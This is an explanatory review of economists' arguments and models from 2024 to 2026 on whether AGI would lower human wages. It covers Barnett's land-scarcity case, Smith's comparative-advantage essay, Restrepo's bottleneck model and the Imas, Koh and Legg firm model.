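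Barnett thinks capital might lag at first, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Tabarrok replies that more labour makes capital more profitable, so investors would build more until wages recovered, though he allows that a shortage of good sites could keep wages lower. With the exponents above, if investors kept building until their return fell back to its old level, capital would increase about 52-fold and the wage would settle at 52 per cent of its original level. Tabarrok objects mainly to the first step, which treats AI as simply more *L* even if its abilities differ from people's.

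With these exponents, the shortage of land lowers wages very slowly. Without technical progress, labour and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage to a tenth. If capital did not grow, labour would have to grow only about 316-fold. Whether wages collapse soon therefore depends mostly on how well capital and technology keep up with the number of AGIs.

Barnett thinks technology may well keep up for many years, since AGIs would also do research, but he argues that it cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AGIs and capital to the same land lowers wages, much as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages then could not stay below subsistence, because workers died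 and labour became scarcer. With AGI, the lower limit is the cost of the energy an AGI needs, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He did not calculate these odds from the formula, and they also reflect his view that laws might protect human workers and that some customers might prefer them.

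Barnett's forecast is about wages rather than welfare, since people could live on dividends, government benefits or charity. In the case where labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, total output and landowners' income grow 63-fold while the wage falls by more than a third. People who owned land or shares in AI companies could be very rich. Barnett is broadly optimistic for this reason, though he does not rule out people losing their property through expropriation or revolution.

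### The argument in 2026

In the introduction to his 2026 repost, Smith complains that most readers thought he was promising good jobs no matter how good AI became. He now says that AI using up the land and energy people need is a bigger economic danger than AI taking everyone's job. He presents the essay as a case for limiting data centres by law, though perhaps not with the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), he called competition for natural resources "the real point" of the original essay.

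That description is generous, because the essay spent more space on opportunity cost and left open whether governments would have to act at all. But the idea predates 2026. A week after the essay first appeared, he told Newman that a limit on the energy going to data centres was the "one simple super-regulation" needed. The change matters because the original argument relied on compute being naturally scarce, which would protect jobs without intervention, whereas now a law may be needed to keep it scarce.

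Smith wrote in August that data centres already used more than 7 per cent of American electricity, and that New York and Texas had paused their construction that summer. He favours legal limits in the long run, but warned that widespread bans would cut off the main source of US growth and put many people out of work.

Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, worries about competition for capital. A large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The same money invested elsewhere would on average support more than 10,000 jobs. He estimates that the capital going into data centres through 2032 will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have in other industries, and he expects this to push wages down rather than cause mass unemployment. This effect does not require AGI. Krugman says he is following Ricardo, who described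 a capitalist putting money that had paid wages into a machine.

American employment had not yet suffered overall. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that the share of prime-age adults in work was near its record. He suggested that AI was creating new tasks, such as deciding what code it should write and checking the result. This is a different explanation from scarce compute. His 2024 argument is about AI that can do every task, so these figures cannot be used to test it.

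The writer David Oks also appealed to comparative advantage in an essay of early 2026, which *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes at length. Part of his argument rests on a different mechanism, which applies when people and AI working together produce more than AI alone. He argues that they do in software, partly because someone still has to tell the AI what the company or the customer wants. In Smith's example, the doctor and the AI never work together, and she has a job because the AI is busy elsewhere. Oks's mechanism could work even with unlimited compute, but it would fail once people had nothing to add to what AI produced. Smith's would still work then, provided compute stayed scarce.

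A critic on LessWrong agreed that people working with AI often outperform AI alone today, but objected that this does not determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. The critic also doubted that most workers have the experience and judgement that complement AI, citing payroll records as evidence. In those records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

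One commenter replied that the critic had misunderstood comparative advantage, and restated Smith's argument that people would have work because using AI for their tasks would have a higher opportunity cost. The commenter granted that wages could still fall arbitrarily low, but thought the goods people want would probably become cheaper too, so the outcome would depend on whether wages or prices fell faster. Food may be the hardest case, because growing it takes land, and Barnett expects a large enough population of AGIs to make land more expensive.

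## What economists' models of 2025 and 2026 say about human wages

Hendrickson's hiring rule compares what a task costs when a person does it with what it costs when AI does it. Rearranged, it sets a limit on the wage for task *j*:

*w* < *c* × *L*(*j*) ÷ *A*(*j*)

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the price of a unit of compute, and *L*(*j*) and *A*(*j*) are what a person and a unit of compute each produce at task *j*. The fraction *L*(*j*) ÷ *A*(*j*) is the amount of compute that would do the person's work, so the person cannot earn more than that compute costs. The same ceiling applies to the doctor's pay in Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, where it drops from $400 to $100 when the price of compute falls from $2,000 to $500 a unit.

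Hendrickson grants that better AI lowers wages relative to the price of compute, because firms want more compute and less labour. He thinks this relative fall in wages keeps people employed by making them the cheaper choice for some tasks again. He argues that running more copies of an AI doesn't prevent this, because the copies also need compute, which raises its price. He also expects new tasks to appear, as a richer society divides work more finely and cheap labour gives firms a reason to find uses for it.

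This explains why people would have jobs, but not how much they would earn. If AI became ten times as productive at every task and the price of compute only doubled, the ceiling on wages would fall to a fifth of what it was. Hendrickson acknowledges the problem, writing that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone lives at subsistence. He responds that firms can invest in automation or in new labour-intensive tasks, and that they choose automation when it is more profitable. If low wages made the new tasks profitable enough, the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) could stop falling.

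Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that wages peak at a particular labour share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above that level, so further automation should raise wages there. Once the share is below that level, more automation would lower wages.

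### Restrepo's economy

The fullest treatment of where wages end up comes from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, supposes that people or computers can do every kind of work:

work done = human labour + compute ÷ *α*

Here *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour, and it varies by type of work. Output depends on all types of work together, with constant returns, so doubling every type doubles output. AGI means that *α* is finite for all work and eventually stops falling. Compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy along with compute. He assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch in work that seems to need one, so such work has a high *α*.

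He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. Output can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, customer support, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

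Computers end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people grew food while compute expanded everything else, the food supply would stay fixed and extra food would become ever more valuable. Eventually it would be worth more than anything else the same compute could make, and compute would move into farming. Supplementary work may never become that valuable, so some of it may still be done only by people.

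### When the trading partner is very large

Restrepo argues in a footnote that this is consistent with Ricardo, even though one might expect AI to specialise and leave the remaining bottlenecks to people. The two-country example never required both sides to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

Ricardo's numbers can be read as the labour needed to make each unit. If Portugal makes both goods, a unit of cloth trades for 1.125 units of wine and England gets the whole gain from trade. An English worker's year then buys 35 per cent more wine than it would without trade, but the English wage is still only 90 per cent of the Portuguese wage.

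In Restrepo's model, compute takes the place of Portuguese labor. A worker's wage equals the value of the compute she saves, so she earns the most in the job where she saves the most compute. English workers make cloth for the same reason, since each replaces 0.9 of a Portuguese worker at cloth but only 0.67 at wine. Comparative advantage still determines which work people do, but AI's productivity at that work limits their pay.

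### Wages and the price of compute

Once computers can do all bottleneck work, and if there is no other kind, output becomes

output = *A* × (compute + compute that would replace all human workers)

where *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker's wage is *A* times the compute that would replace her. People who do supplementary work that computers leave alone earn less than this, or it would pay to automate them as well.

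In Restrepo's model, the price of compute settles at a constant, *A*, instead of rising without limit as Smith claimed. Once algorithms stop improving, adding compute can only lower its price or leave it unchanged. The price does not fall to zero, because additional compute can expand every bottleneck together and always has equally valuable uses.

Restrepo measures wages and prices in units of output, which makes the ceiling less alarming than it looks in dollars. When the price of compute falls from $2,000 to $500 a unit, the doctor's ceiling falls by three-quarters. If compute alone makes everything she buys, those goods also become three-quarters cheaper, so $100 buys what $400 did. She loses if AI improves more at medicine than at other work, or if she spends much of her income on things that compute cannot make cheaper, such as land.

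Restrepo's conclusion that wages stop growing with the economy holds when technology is fixed. He also has a version in which computers do scientific research, where the level of technology multiplies the whole formula for output and therefore also multiplies wages and the price of compute. If compute grows by 30 per cent a year, and new ideas become harder to find at a rate that lets technology grow a third as fast, output grows by 40 per cent a year and wages by 10 per cent. Restrepo does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his equations, and it means Smith's claim partly holds for as long as technology keeps improving.

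In both versions the labour share falls towards zero, because the number of people is fixed while compute grows. Restrepo puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, all existing computers together at 10^21, and the eventual limit of computing capacity at perhaps 10^54. On these figures eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers, so a labour share near zero is a long way off. It would come sooner if AI could do human work with much less computation than a brain uses.

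### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn no less than they did before AGI. His proof resembles the argument that a country can always return to autarky.

1. Before AGI there is no compute, and all output goes to workers as wages.
2. Now move a representative 1 per cent of workers into a zone without AGI, where they work as they used to. With constant returns, they produce 1 per cent of the old output, which equals 1 per cent of the old total wage.
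3. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding to it. In a competitive market that is their current pay, or 1 per cent of the new total wage.
4. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move cannot raise output. The loss must be at least as large as the gain, and the new total wage is at least as large as the old.

The result covers total pay, so some workers can still lose. It also compares AGI with a world that has no computers. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question whether workers would be paid the value of what they add if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

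The proof fails if production needs something else that is scarce. People in the zone need land to grow food, and they have to outbid AI companies for it. If they take 1 per cent of the land with them, the rest of the economy loses the rent on that land as well as their wages. The argument then shows only that the total of wages and rents does not fall. An economy could go from 90 in wages and 10 in rent to 50 in wages and 60 in rent without contradicting it. In Barnett's model, for example, a fixed supply of land lowers wages while landowners grow rich.

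Restrepo acknowledges the gap but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole does own them, but that does not help a worker who rents her home. The expansion of supply is Restrepo's expectation about technology and is not part of the model. Thompson and colleagues add that the results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

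### Whether compute or algorithms set the pace

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Restrepo finds that total wages rise steadily in this case. A group's pay falls while computers take over one of its tasks, then recovers as its members move to other tasks.

If algorithms rather than compute limit automation, the necessary compute is already available, and firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Workers with skills AI still lacks earn a premium, which disappears suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks. Total wages can also fall if the new system is only slightly better than the people it replaces. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) likewise argues that automation could help workers, but only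 if it vastly outperforms them.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the case limited by algorithms. He compares the premium to that of construction workers on American data centres, who earn about 32 per cent more than those on other projects.

*If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes from a simulation that displacement depends mainly on what AI can do. The simulation sorts desk work into five levels of difficulty and compares the compute each level needs with forecasts of supply. In one scenario, employment is 28 per cent below its baseline by 2030, and compute does not limit AI. In a slower one, AI does most of the work by 2040, yet everyone who wants a job has one and wages have risen. In the fastest, almost no human workers remain by 2034,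 and desk work still uses well under the available compute.

The simulation relies on guesses about how much text an AI must generate to replace an hour of human work, such as 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for routine tasks and ten billion for frontier research. The post says most of these guesses came "out of thin air and intuition". Combined with its estimate of the computation per token, they imply that Restrepo's 10^21 operations a second could do the routine work of 36 to 360 million people at once, but the work of only 360 to 3,600 frontier researchers. If the guesses are even roughly right, scarce compute would protect researchers for a time but do little for clerks.

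In the simulation, AI is also a perfect substitute for human labor in any task it can do, and the user chooses how much new demand cheaper work creates. The simulation therefore doesn't settle Smith's main point, that society may find enormously valuable new uses for compute. According to the post, compute would indeed become a limit if many such uses existed.

Thompson and colleagues give reasons why the supply of compute might fall short of expectations. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, and they warn that without better chips or algorithms, more compute will cost proportionally more. By Smith's reasoning, this would help workers. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, and such progress makes people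 cheaper to replace even without new chips.

### Pay inside firms

In Restrepo's model, workers compete with AI one task at a time. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) instead model competition between firms. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. The working paper, dated 31 October, sets out the theory behind *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an essay they published two days earlier through the DeepMind Institute.

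In their main example, six coders and six writers are each very good at one skill and poor at the other, and two coordinators are poor at both but help larger teams work together. A balanced team is nearly three times as competent as any of its members. An AI is then introduced that matches the average person working alone and costs 1 per copy. All fourteen people keep their jobs because their teams still outperform the AI, but competition from AI firms lowers the price of what they make.

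| | Before AI | With AI at the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 |
| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 |
| Price of a unit of output | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Output a specialist's wage buys | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| Output a coordinator's wage buys | 8.0 | 6.4 |

Imas and colleagues stress the fall in wages, which is 30 per cent for specialists when measured against the cost of running a copy of the AI. The later price and the last two rows, which follow from their formulas, show a milder result. Specialists can buy about 4 per cent more of the product than before, coordinators a fifth less, and the group as a whole slightly more. This fits Restrepo's proof, but it does little for people who spend much of their pay on rent.

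When AI exceeds every human at both coding and writing but still coordinates poorly, specialists' pay falls to 0.39 and coordinators' to 0.48. Output in the larger of the example's two markets also becomes more than five times cheaper, so purchasing power again falls less than pay does. If AI also becomes better than people at coordinating, the coordinators lose their jobs, while the specialists keep theirs in the smaller market. Imas and colleagues attribute this to comparative advantage, but they describe only AI that has just overtaken people at coordinating, not what happens as it improves further.

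People can refuse to work in this model, unlike in Restrepo's. In the main example they have an alternative worth 0.25, such as staying at home. When Imas and colleagues raise that value to 1 and let AI's coordination improve, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once, at the point where AI firms become cheaper than human firms paying the minimum people will accept. Employment figures would not show beforehand that this was coming. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment.

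### Work that people want a person to do

The ceiling on wages disappears for work that no amount of compute can replace. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay that MIT FutureTech featured in April 2026, Imas expects such work to grow. He calls it the relational sector, which covers goods and services whose value lies partly in the person who provides them. He argues that as machines make other things cheap, people will spend more of their income on this sector and workers will move into it, much as 40 per cent of the American workforce once left farms for factories and offices.

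Restrepo's assumption rules this out. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and asks who would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Both examples are persuasive because patients mainly want to get well. Thompson and colleagues offer sport as a counterexample, since spectators pay partly to watch humans struggle.

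If people spent a tenth of all income on work that only a person could do, about a tenth of income would go to wages however much compute grew, so the labour share would not fall to zero. That fraction is therefore crucial, but there is little evidence about its size. Imas's main example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But its chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes, so it is unclear from this case how much customers would pay for the barista alone.
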